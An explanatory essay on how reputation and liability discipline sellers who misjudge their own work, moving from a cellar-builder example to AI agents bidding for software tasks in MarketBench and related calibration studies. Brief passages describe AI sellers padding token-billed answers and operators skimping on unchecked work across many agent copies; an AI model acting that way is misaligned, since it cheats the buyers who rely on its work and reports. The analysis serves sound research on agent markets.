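# Reputation and liability in markets where sellers misjudge their own work, and their counterparts for AI agents

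## Why buyers cannot rely on what sellers say about their own work

Reputation and liability help markets for services cope with promises that buyers cannot check. A seller's reputation is what buyers believe about that seller because of its track record (the observable history of its past jobs and their outcomes), together with the future business this belief brings. Liability is a duty to pay for the loss that failed or harmful work causes. Reputation was already helping strangers trade with one another at the fairs of medieval Europe, as Tadelis notes in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. Reputation and liability have both lately drawn new interest because of AI agents, which are software systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. These agents could bid for jobs as human contractors do, and early tests suggest that they forecast their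 own success poorly.

### Three failures behind one bad job

Suppose a homeowner asks three builders for offers to waterproof a cellar and gets similar letters at similar prices. The homeowner will find out whether the work succeeded only after a winter or two. One builder knows that his crew has botched such jobs before and keeps quiet about it. Another sincerely expects to succeed but has no good basis for this, because he has never dealt with this kind of ground. The third has the skill but saves money by leaving out a layer of membrane that nobody will see behind the plaster.

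Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed how sellers who hide a known weakness affect a market. In his example, used-car owners learn over time whether their car is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. Every car should change hands, since buyers value it more than its owner does, but at a price p only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price drives out the best remaining cars, and in this example no trade takes place at any price. Economists call the general problem adverse selection, meaning that worse sellers win business because buyers cannot tell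 them from better ones. Among builders, careful crews with higher costs leave the trade.

The missing membrane is a case of moral hazard, in which a seller performs badly because the buyer cannot observe or reward its effort. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) distinguishes this from the problem of hidden skill with the example of a company that hires consultants. The company may screen them successfully for skill and still fear that they will slack once they have the contract. A remedy for one problem can leave the other unsolved, because finding out how skilled a seller is differs from influencing how hard it works.

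A builder who does not know whether he can do the job has what may be called unreliable private information, meaning that his belief about his own ability or cost is missing, noisy or biased, even though he reports it honestly. Akerlof showed that buyers and sellers who share the same estimates of quality still trade, at a price that reflects the expected quality. A homeowner and a builder who both put the chances of success at fifty-fifty can therefore agree on a price that reflects those odds. Problems arise when the seller's estimate is wrong and the price depends on it. Questioning the builder more closely or rewarding him for honesty will not help the homeowner then, because the builder already says what he believes.

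### What an auction needs from a bid

An auction makes the price depend on the seller's estimate very directly. Suppose the homeowner will pay only if the cellar is dry. A builder spends c on the attempt either way, succeeds with probability p, and receives his bid b on success. His expected profit is pb − c, which is zero at

b = c/p.

A builder who succeeds half the time has to recover the cost of two attempts from each success. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) applies this break-even bid to AI agents competing for tasks and shows why such an auction is attractive. In its example, a strong, expensive agent and a weak, cheap one each learn before bidding whether they can do the task. The task then goes to the cheapest agent that can do it, or to neither if neither can. The buyer does at least as well as by always hiring the strong agent, always hiring the weak one, or paying both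 to try. Fradkin and Krishnan note that the agents don't need perfect foresight, but bidding adds little if their estimates are only a noisy copy of what the buyer already knows.

Payment on success also solves much of two of the homeowner's problems. A builder who knows that he fails half the time gains nothing by boasting, because he would lose money at the price his boast implies. A builder who skimps risks his own fee, at least to the extent that a winter or two will expose the skimping. But the contract does not deter a builder who sincerely overestimates his own work, because he bids too low and still expects a profit.

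In the following case, each builder would spend $900 trying to make the cellar dry, and a dry cellar is worth $3,000 to the homeowner. Each builder bids the price at which he thinks he would break even, and the winner receives his bid if he succeeds.

| Builder | True chance of success | Chance he believes he has | Bid | Builder's expected profit | Homeowner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
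| Overconfident | 50% | 90% | $1,000 | −$400 | $1,000 |
| Accurate | 75% | 75% | $1,200 | $0 | $1,350 |

The overconfident builder wins by bidding $200 less than his rival, but he needed to ask for $1,800 to break even. The homeowner pays less if the job succeeds but is still worse off on average, and the two parties together lose $750 compared with hiring the better builder. A second-price rule, under which the winner receives the next-lowest bid, would not fix this. The overconfident builder would receive $1,200 for a success and lose $300 on average instead of $400.

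The builder's overconfidence does not always hurt the homeowner. If the dry cellar were worth less than $1,600 to her, she would do better with the overconfident builder, whose losses would pay for her gain. This is true only if a failure does her no harm beyond leaving her without a dry cellar. If it also cracks the foundation, she may well lose that advantage.

An auction tends to select the most overconfident builder, even when all the bidders are honest and have no general tendency to overestimate themselves. Suppose ten builders each have a 70% chance of success, and each honestly estimates it at either 60% or 80%, with equal probability. Their estimates are right on average, but the lowest bid comes from a builder who believes his chance is 80% unless all ten underestimate, which happens less than once in a thousand auctions. He bids $1,125, although his true break-even price is about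 $1,286. Extra bidders normally protect a buyer, but here they make it more likely that someone has greatly overestimated his chance and bid too low.

The effect resembles the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very likely fall short of the value of the coins, and the winning bid will exceed it. He credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who noticed in 1971 that a firm can estimate the value of oil tracts correctly on average and still lose money. Athenarium's *The winner-loser* quotes them as saying that such a bidder "tends to win at the worst times". The parallel is not exact, because the coins are worth the same to everyone whereas builders differ in skill, so a builder learns less about his own chances from others' higher bids. He could protect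 himself without knowing anything about his rivals by correcting his impression for how often impressions of that strength have proved right. In the example of the ten, a builder who knew that people like him succeed 70% of the time would ignore his impression.

Thaler notes that fully rational bidders would make such corrections and escape the curse, but that the right bid is hard to work out. Experience seems to help little. In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) ran laboratory auctions with construction executives and students, and the executives suffered from the winner's curse despite their years in the business. In *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, Dyer and Kagel (1996) found that such executives succeed in the field partly because the industry has mechanisms that let a contractor escape the consequences of a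 bid that was too low. If that is right, some of what looks like good judgment among builders is an effect of these mechanisms.

A homeowner who gets a surprisingly low bid from a builder also may not know whether it is a mistake or a strategy. *Construction Bidding and the Winner's Curse* lists inaccurate cost estimates and the arrival of new contractors among the causes of underbidding, along with the plan to win the job with a low bid and make up the loss through change orders and claims.

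### Which failures reputation and liability could address

A track record lets the homeowner judge a builder without relying on his word. If three of his last ten cellars stayed dry, she can use that figure whether he has hidden it or never added it up. A record therefore reveals both concealed weakness and sincere overconfidence, which few other remedies do. It also rewards effort, provided that later customers will see the result and the builder wants their business. The builder may learn from the record too, and he can take it into account in his next bid.

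How much a builder learns from past jobs depends on how alike the jobs are. Karl (2016) points out that construction projects are usually unique, so data from earlier projects give only a rough guide, and the true cost of a job remains uncertain until it is finished. A builder whose forty cellars in sandy soil have all stayed dry may still be guessing about whether a cellar in clay will.

Liability makes bad work more expensive for the seller. Akerlof listed guarantees first among the institutions that counteract uncertain quality, because a guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A builder who knows that his cellars leak will expect a guarantee to be expensive to honour, so he must charge more for it or refuse to give one. Either response tells the homeowner that the cellar may leak. The builder also saves nothing by leaving out the waterproof membrane if he later has to pay damages.

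The honest but overconfident builder responds much less to liability when he bids, because he underestimates his chance of failure and so adds too little to his price for damages. Liability affects him mostly afterwards, through his losses. The builder in the table already loses $400 on an average job without paying any damages, and damages would deepen the loss. Either he revises his opinion of himself or he runs out of money and leaves the market. Driving him out of the market has the advantage of requiring no self-knowledge from anyone, but customers suffer failed jobs in the meantime. It also works only if the losses fall on whoever decides the next bid, and if equally overconfident newcomers do not replace those who leave.

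### Why the question arises for AI agents

Researchers have begun to test the once speculative idea of paying AI agents through markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe a digital economy in which AI agents search and make deals for people. *Diagon* (2026) presents a test market whose agents may not carry out their own tasks and must hire one another through sealed bids. The market records the outcome of each job in a reputation history. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulate markets in which AI sellers can profit from what buyers do not know, and vary both liability and reputation.

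The question about reputation and liability comes from *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, an essay by Fradkin and Krishnan that accompanies their MarketBench paper. They report that the most overconfident of six AI models won by far the largest share of the simulated auctions, and they attribute this to missing or unreliable private information. They add that "humans often also lack private information or incentives to complete tasks", that people use reputation and liability to discipline the market in such situations, and that it would be interesting to think about what the analogues for agents would be. They also suggest weighting each agent's bid by a quality score based partly on its reputation. In the paper, they list reputation and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the work, among the institutions still to come.

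Interest in markets for agents' work draws on an argument against central planning in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", that no central authority can collect it, and that prices let people benefit from it without possessing it. Similarly, agents' bids are meant to convey knowledge that the buyer, or a program that assigns tasks centrally, lacks about how well an agent suits a particular task.

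Sellers of AI agents' work may have private information about it, even though advanced AI models are few and anyone can test them. Fradkin and Krishnan give two reasons. First, even when a model's design is public, nobody can fully predict how it will do on a given task or what the attempt will cost. Second, an agent also includes the tools, software environment and background material supplied by its operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, pays its costs and collects its earnings. When the operator and the buyer are different parties, the operator has information that the buyer lacks. The second reason seems stronger, because a fact that nobody can predict is not yet anyone's private information.

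All three of the homeowner's problems have counterparts for AI agents. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, expect adverse selection to be worst when an agent is new, because the public has little experience of it and test scores are an uncertain guide to real work. Their example of moral hazard is billing by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Many AI services charge this way, so the seller gains from answers that are longer than necessary. They also assume that an agent has imperfect information about its own ability and has to learn from trials and real jobs. They still expect its estimate of its ability to be more accurate in general than its reputation, because the estimate can draw on private evidence as well as the public record. MarketBench gives reason to doubt this for present models,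 since for four of the six a plain average success rate was a better forecast than the model's own estimate.

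## How well AI agents predict their own success and cost

To bid sensibly, an AI agent must forecast its chance of success and the cost of the attempt. Fradkin and Krishnan built MarketBench to test whether AI models can make these forecasts. They took 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs from about a dozen open-source Python projects. For each task, six models read the bug report and the commands that would check the fix, then stated the probability that they could complete the task in one attempt and the number of tokens they expected to use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these forecasts with actual attempts, in which the models could run tests and revise their work. An attempt counted as a success if the fix passed the tests.

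### Forecasts for 93 software tasks

The six models did about equally well on the tasks, but their confidence differed widely.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Improvement on a constant forecast | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | +6.0% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | +1.8% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
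| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −11.1% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −19.5% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −11.1% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −30.5% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The fourth column is based on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 if the attempt succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Always forecasting Gemini's actual success rate of 80.6% would score 0.156 on its attempts. Only the two Claude models beat a constant forecast of their own success rate. This comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because nobody knows the exact success rate before the attempts, but the constant forecast also uses no information about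 any particular task.

All six models underestimated their token use, and Gemini used about thirty times as many tokens as it had forecast. It is unclear how large the typical error was, because the published figures conflict. The main text of the paper gives the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens as 0.02, while its appendix gives 0.19. Fradkin and Krishnan's accompanying essay first gives the median as 0.2 and attributes the 0.02 to Gemini, but later uses 0.02 for all the models. The averages in the table fit a figure near 0.2 much better than 0.02.

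### How confidence turns into bids

Fradkin and Krishnan did not ask the models for prices. They calculated each bid from the model's forecasts, using the break-even rule c/p with an added penalty for failure. An agent that spends c on an attempt, receives b if it succeeds and pays a penalty D if it fails expects a profit of pb − c − D(1 − p). This is zero at

b = (c + D(1 − p))/p.

The test used a $2 penalty and compared each bid with a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, drawn at random between $0 and $1. A model won the task if its bid was below the reserve price, and it would receive the reserve price if it succeeded. The models did not bid against one another.

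Because the penalty is at least twice the price, the bid depends heavily on stated confidence. If token costs are ignored, Gemini's average forecast of 92.9% gives a bid of 2 × 0.071/0.929, or $0.15, which is lower than about 85% of the reserve prices. A forecast equal to its actual success rate of 80.6% would have given a bid of $0.48 and won about 52% of auctions. GPT-5.2 solved the same share of the tasks, but its average forecast of 63.2% gives a bid of $1.16, which is above every possible reserve price. Any model that forecasts a success rate below two thirds will likewise bid too high to win.

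The next table shows these calculated bids alongside the results Fradkin and Krishnan report. GPT-5.2 still won a few auctions because its forecasts varied from task to task. The last column shows what each model would have earned if it had correctly predicted which tasks it could solve and bid only on those.

| Model | Bid at average confidence | Share this bid would win | Reported share won | Reported profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
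|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.61 | 39% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.64 | 36% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | $0.15 | 85% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.16 | 0% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | $1.02 | 0% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | $1.26 | 0% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

Gemini's reported profit of $0.30 per task is hard to reconcile with these rules. With a bid of $0.15, it would win at an average price of about $0.58. It would collect this price on 80.6% of the jobs it won and pay $2 on each of the others, which leaves less than $0.07 per task even before token costs. Gemini could have earned $0.30 if, on nearly all the tasks it was going to fail, it had bid too high to win, but a model that could predict its failures that well would have easily beaten the constant forecast. Multiplying the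 success rate by the gap between price and bid, with no separate charge for failures, gives about $0.29, but the paper does not describe such a calculation, so the figure remains unexplained. The discrepancy matters because an overconfident bidder should earn less than an accurate one, and the reported profit makes Gemini look like the most successful of the six.

### Why being right on average is not enough

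A forecaster can be right on average and still not help decide who should do which job. Calibration means stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 80% of the jobs given an 80% chance of success do succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to jobs that will succeed than to jobs that will fail. A model that succeeds 80.6% of the time and assigns every job an 80.6% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

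Under MarketBench's rules, the perfectly calibrated model that can't tell which tasks it will solve would bid $0.48 every time and earn about $0.11 per task, ignoring token costs. A model with the same success rate that knew which tasks it could solve would earn about $0.40, so nearly three quarters of the possible profit depends on telling the tasks apart.

GPT-5.2 illustrates the difference. Adding 17 percentage points to each of its forecasts would make them right on average, but their Brier score would then only match that of the constant forecast. A buyer who took the adjusted forecasts at face value would predict success no better than one who used the average success rate for every task.

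Fradkin and Krishnan tried to improve the models' forecasts by giving each model a short card with its own history. The card listed the model's success rate on the other tasks, its average stated confidence and how far it had underestimated its token use. If at least five of the other tasks came from the same software project, the card gave separate figures for those. For one task from the algebra library SymPy, for example, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that the model had solved 81.5% of 92 other tasks and 85.7% of the 21 from SymPy, and that it had been too pessimistic about both groups.

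The card improved calibration. Average stated confidence across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, against an actual success rate of 79.0%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and actual success when forecasts are grouped into bands, fell from 0.107 to 0.062. The average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169 but was still slightly worse than the constant forecast's, although the card had given the models nearly all the information they needed to make the same forecast.

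Average profit fell only slightly, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, although wins shifted from Gemini towards the OpenAI models. Fradkin and Krishnan explain that the card showed how good a model was in general but gave too little information about the task at hand. This fits the arithmetic above, but the profit figures are weak evidence for it. Gemini's unexplained $0.30 makes up more than half of the six models' total profit before the card, so an error in that figure could hide a real gain.

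### The live test on fifty tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for real work, on 50 of the tasks. Each model named a price and stated its chance of success. The operator, which paid the running costs itself, ranked the bids by

score = p(U − a) − (1 − p)F − c,

where p is the stated chance of success, U the value of a completed task (always 90 internal credits), a the price asked, F a penalty for failure and c the expected running cost. The highest positive score won. If the winner failed, a different model got a second and last attempt.

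The penalty was larger for bidders that claimed a higher chance of success, which was meant to discourage overconfidence. But the score is calculated from each bidder's claim, with no correction for overconfidence. For any price below 90 credits and any stated chance above 25%, claiming a higher chance raises the score, because the larger penalty is multiplied by a smaller stated chance of failure. An overconfident model is therefore more likely to win the task, just as it is when the lowest price wins. It pays the penalty only after it fails, when the operator has already paid for the attempt.

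The market solved 29 of the 50 tasks, while GPT-5.2, working alone with two attempts per task, solved 24. The market solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 missed, and GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the market missed. Fradkin and Krishnan acknowledge that the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). The market also had the advantage of using a different model for the second attempt. To separate the effect of bidding from that of having a variety of models, they replaced the auction with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that assigned the work after reading the tasks, the names of the available models, hints about their costs and summaries of their reputations. The router solved 27 tasks, while a rerun of the market under the same conditions solved 23. They attribute the market's lower score to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly.

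In another run, the models received their own histories before bidding, along with instructions to start from their past success rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and go higher only if there was direct evidence that the task was easier than average. The market solved 28 tasks. On the benchmark's averages, Gemini's estimate would start at about 68%, well below its actual success rate of 81%. Some of the improvement may come from lowering Gemini's estimates rather than from better self-knowledge.

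These comparisons are weak evidence. The runs that solved 29 and 23 tasks used nominally the same market, so chance alone can produce a difference of six tasks, and the market and the router differed by only four. Bidding may have added nothing to a good mix of models, or it may have helped or hurt modestly.

### Other forecasts made before an attempt

In MarketBench, only Gemini was overconfident on average. The other five models were too pessimistic, the three GPT models by 13 to 17 percentage points. Other studies that ask models for a forecast before the attempt mostly find overconfidence. MarketBench's tasks were fairly easy for its models, which may explain the difference. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found that they were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest.

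Agents do become overconfident on harder software tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. The forecasting agents could explore the code but not run or change it. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success on average, but only 22% of the attempts succeeded. Asking several models would not have exposed the problem, because the three models agreed about whether an attempt would succeed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

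Kaddour and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Forecasts made before the attempt scored 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini. These figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks, and even the best could reflect chance. Forecasts made after reviewing the finished work were no better, scoring 0.55, 0.58 and 0.51 respectively.

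Calibration was much easier to fix. A standard statistical correction based on actual outcomes cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's post-attempt forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a correction adjusts every forecast by the same formula and leaves their order unchanged. A buyer that keeps records can therefore correct a bidder's general overconfidence without the bidder's help, but it cannot supply information about particular tasks that the forecasts lack.

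*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested how well models forecast their own success on jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. On one job, the large model GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An auction that relied on these forecasts would give the job to the cheaper model, which is usually the small one. Across two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points and the small models by 22 to 41.

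In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models learn from costly failures. They offered each model nine contracts in a row for short programming tasks, chosen so that the model could solve about half. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew which tasks it could solve would average $0.50 per contract offered. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

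Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its results to accept fewer jobs. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. They rose because it declined more of the jobs it already considered doubtful, not because it got better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and continued to earn roughly nothing. Losses can apparently teach some models to be more cautious, which is useful even when their ability to pick the right jobs doesn't improve.

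*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents predict their token use on software tasks after looking at the working environment. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model's predictions were too low. Token use also varied when the same agent repeated a task. Its most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases runs differed by a factor of 30. Even an agent with perfect self-knowledge could not predict this variation exactly, so its bid would have to cover its average cost, and its operator would need enough money to pay for the expensive runs.

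### Whether newer models do better

Barkan and colleagues compared three families of models on 1,140 programming tasks and found that newer and larger models usually predicted their own success no better than their predecessors did. The Claude models were an exception, with each successive model less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks it would solve from those it would fail.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could predict its own success on open problems in geometry. The model listed problems it had at least a 50% chance of solving by its own estimate, then tried to solve them. Across the 87 problems that remained after checks, it forecast a success rate of 62% and achieved 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%.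 Its forecasts were still of some practical use for identifying the problems it was more likely to solve, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70.

Letting the model choose its own problems probably made it look more overconfident. The problems a model predicts it can solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated, much as the lowest bid in an auction tends to come from a bidder that has underestimated the job. Buyers would face the same bias in a market where agents decide which jobs to bid on.

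Progress is clearer when models rate their confidence in an answer they have already given. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.251 (lower is better), while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found less of a trend in how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all had an AUROC close to 0.80, and GPT-5.4 reached only 0.65.

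Such results are weak evidence about bidding, because a model can judge an answer more easily once it has worked it out. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured self-assessment both before and after solving mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 before solving them, which is no better than chance, and 0.79 afterwards. A bidder has to commit before solving the problem, unless it does much of the work without knowing whether it will be paid.

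Developers could also train models to forecast. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that they should, since training has so far rewarded models for solving tasks but not for predicting whether they can. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a way to teach an agent to estimate its chances at each step of a task, using the successes and failures that training already produces. It reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome. An agent could use this signal to decide when to stop working and save its operator money, but to bid on a task, it needs an estimate before it starts.

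### Whether buyers could test the models themselves

If models forecast so poorly, a buyer might do better to test the models and ignore their forecasts. Fradkin and Krishnan reply that an agent also includes its operator's tools and context.

A buyer who tests only the model can badly misjudge both the success rate and the cost of an agent built on it. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the 50 tasks in the benchmark's well-equipped environment, but only 24 in the live test, where it could not run tests and had to submit each repair in one go. That difference of 26 percentage points is about five times the gap between the best and worst of the six models in the benchmark. With a third set of tools and twice the time, GPT-5.2 solved 35 tasks but used over 70 times as many tokens as in the live test.

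This shows that an operator may have information that a buyer lacks, but not that the model itself has it. In MarketBench, the information that improved the forecasts came from records of past attempts, which the researchers compiled and gave to the models. An operator could do the same for its agents, and a buyer who could see enough past jobs could compile much of the same information without asking the agent.

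## How a reputation makes honest work pay

Economists explain in two different ways how a record of past jobs can lead to better work. In one explanation, the seller can do good work but needs a reason to, and the prospect of further business provides it. In the other, nobody knows how good the seller is, including the seller, and each finished job improves everyone's estimate. People call both reputation and easily confuse them. The prospect of further business can discipline a builder who knowingly cuts corners, but it does little about one who sincerely overrates himself, because that problem calls for learning from finished jobs.

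### Future business as a reward

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers keeps a seller honest if no court will enforce his promises. Suppose a builder can save an amount s on a job by using a cheap sealant that looks like the good one. The cellar soon leaks, every potential customer hears of it before his next job, and nobody hires him again. If he uses the good sealant, he earns a profit margin of m on this job and on every later one. With an interest rate of r between one job and the next, the later profits are worth m/r today. He stays honest if m/r is at least s, or

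m ≥ r × s.

If the cheap sealant saves him $20 and r is 5%, the margin must be at least $1 per job, because a dollar on every future job is worth $20 today, the same amount he would save by cheating once.

If customers discover the cheap sealant only with probability q, cheating costs him q × m/r on average, and the condition becomes

m ≥ r × s / q.

When they discover one case in four, the builder needs a margin of $4. Shapiro (1980) derived the same adjustment in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, using a model where sellers choose among many levels of quality.

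Klein and Leffler conclude that if the price only covers the cost of good work, the builder will always cheat, however well customers share news, and that customers who understand this will pay only for poor work. To get good work, customers must pay more than the work costs to do, and Klein and Leffler liken the extra to "protection money". The break-even bids in MarketBench include no such extra, so an operator whose agents bid this way has no future profit to lose by cutting corners that the buyer's checks don't catch.

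In Shapiro's model, such profits don't attract newcomers who would drive the price down, because customers have no reason to trust a newcomer and will pay him only the price of poor work. If he does good work anyway, he loses $20 on his first job and earns it back at a dollar a job. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Shapiro describes the margin as compensation for this investment. Klein and Leffler's firms invest instead in things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign.

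### Where the reward is too small

The next table shows the margin that keeps the same builder from cheating to save $20 under less favorable conditions. The interest rate between jobs is 5% unless the table gives a different one.

| Situation | Margin needed per job |
|---|---|
| Everyone hears of the cheating before the next job | $1.00 |
| The builder has a 10% chance of retiring after each job | $3.33 |
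| Customers discover one case in four | $4.00 |
| Ten years pass between jobs, at 5% a year | $12.58 |
| A cheating builder can take ten jobs at once | $18.18 |
| Customers leave after any failure, and 20% of honest jobs fail, against 45% of skimped ones | $20.00 |
| Everyone knows which job is the last | No margin is enough |

Long gaps between jobs make future profit worth less today. Shapiro shows that slow discovery has a similar effect. If nobody hears about a leak until the builder has done ten jobs, he can use cheap sealant on all ten, and he again needs a margin of $12.58. A family may waterproof only one cellar in a lifetime, so the threat of lost business works only if other customers hear about the result. Klein and Leffler point to franchise chains, where customers who rarely visit the same outlet twice can still pool their experience of the chain.

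The builder also needs a larger margin to stay honest if he can take on much more work when he cheats. A builder who normally does one job at a time might accept ten, skimp on all of them and disappear. Raising the margin also makes cheating more profitable, because he collects it on every skimped job. If he can take 21 jobs at once, no margin is high enough to keep him honest. Klein and Leffler therefore expect reputation to fail where a cheat can expand output at little extra cost. This is a concern with AI agents because an operator can run many copies of one.

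Reputation fails completely when customers know which job will be the builder's last. He has nothing to lose by cheating on that job, so customers will pay only for poor work. He then has nothing to lose on the job before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Klein and Leffler note that the threat of losing future business can still work if customers know that the builder will retire someday but not when. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers markets in which a long run of low quality forces a firm out, possibly before it has had time to profit from a reputation. The opposite problem arises where a seller can easily escape a bad record by returning under a new name, which Klein and Leffler assume is impossible.

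Honest failures are more expensive than they may seem. If customers leave after any failure, and honest work fails with probability a and skimped work with probability b, the condition is

m ≥ s × (r + a)/(b − a).

When a is 20% and b is 45%, skimping raises the builder's chance of losing all his customers by 25 percentage points, the same as when customers discover one cheat in four. But he needs a margin of $20 instead of $4, because even an honest builder can expect to lose his customers after about five jobs and so has much less future profit to protect. Even with an interest rate of zero, he would need $16. This case is relevant to AI agents because the models in MarketBench failed on about a fifth of their tasks while presumably doing their best.

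Reputation can reward quality even if not all customers react so harshly. In Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), customers judge quality imperfectly even after using a product, and some dissatisfied customers leave. Firms with better products still end up with more customers, because they lose fewer and gain more through word of mouth.

### Learning about ability that nobody knows

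Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied managers who work hard to impress future employers, a motive that economists call career concerns. His model also fits a builder. The value of a job depends on the builder's ability, his effort and luck. Neither he nor his customers know his ability, but they begin with the same estimate of it. Customers pay in advance what they expect the work to be worth. Everyone then sees how the job turned out and revises the estimate:

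new estimate = (k × old estimate + latest result)/(k + 1).

Here k is the number of finished jobs that would be as informative as the old estimate, and it rises by one with each job. Customers subtract the effort they expected of him from the latest result before counting it.

Suppose the first estimate is as informative as four jobs, the interest rate is again 5% between jobs, and the builder expects to keep working indefinitely.

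| Jobs already on the record | Weight of the next result | Fall in the estimate if the next job is worth $100 less than expected | Value today of the extra future pay from $1 of extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $20.00 | $1.39 |
| 20 | 4% | $4.00 | $0.51 |
| 100 | 1% | $0.95 | $0.16 |

An extra dollar's worth of work on the first job raises the builder's pay by 20 cents on the second, 17 cents on the third and so on, a total worth $1.39 today. Effort is efficient when the return is exactly $1, so he works too hard at first and too little later. His extra effort doesn't fool customers, who know that newcomers try hard and allow for it. He still has to make it, because they would mistake the results of normal effort for a lack of ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics and found the results qualitatively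 unchanged.

This theory suits sellers with unreliable private information because the builder need not know anything that his customers don't, and he and they both learn from his record. But Holmstrom's builder starts with a sensible estimate, unlike an overconfident one. Suppose the earlier builder, who expects to succeed on 90% of his jobs but succeeds on half, holds his belief as firmly as if he had seen nine successes in ten jobs. After ten real jobs, five of them successful, he has 14 successes in 20 and estimates his chance of success at 70%. His break-even bid has risen from $1,000 to $1,286, but it should be $1,800. After thirty real jobs, he still bids only $1,500.

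Customers who look only at the record would estimate 50% after the first ten jobs, long before the builder's own estimate came close to that. This matters most with sellers that hardly react to their losses, as happened with GPT-4.1. But ten jobs are a small sample. A builder who succeeds 75% of the time has about an 8% chance of five or fewer successes in ten.

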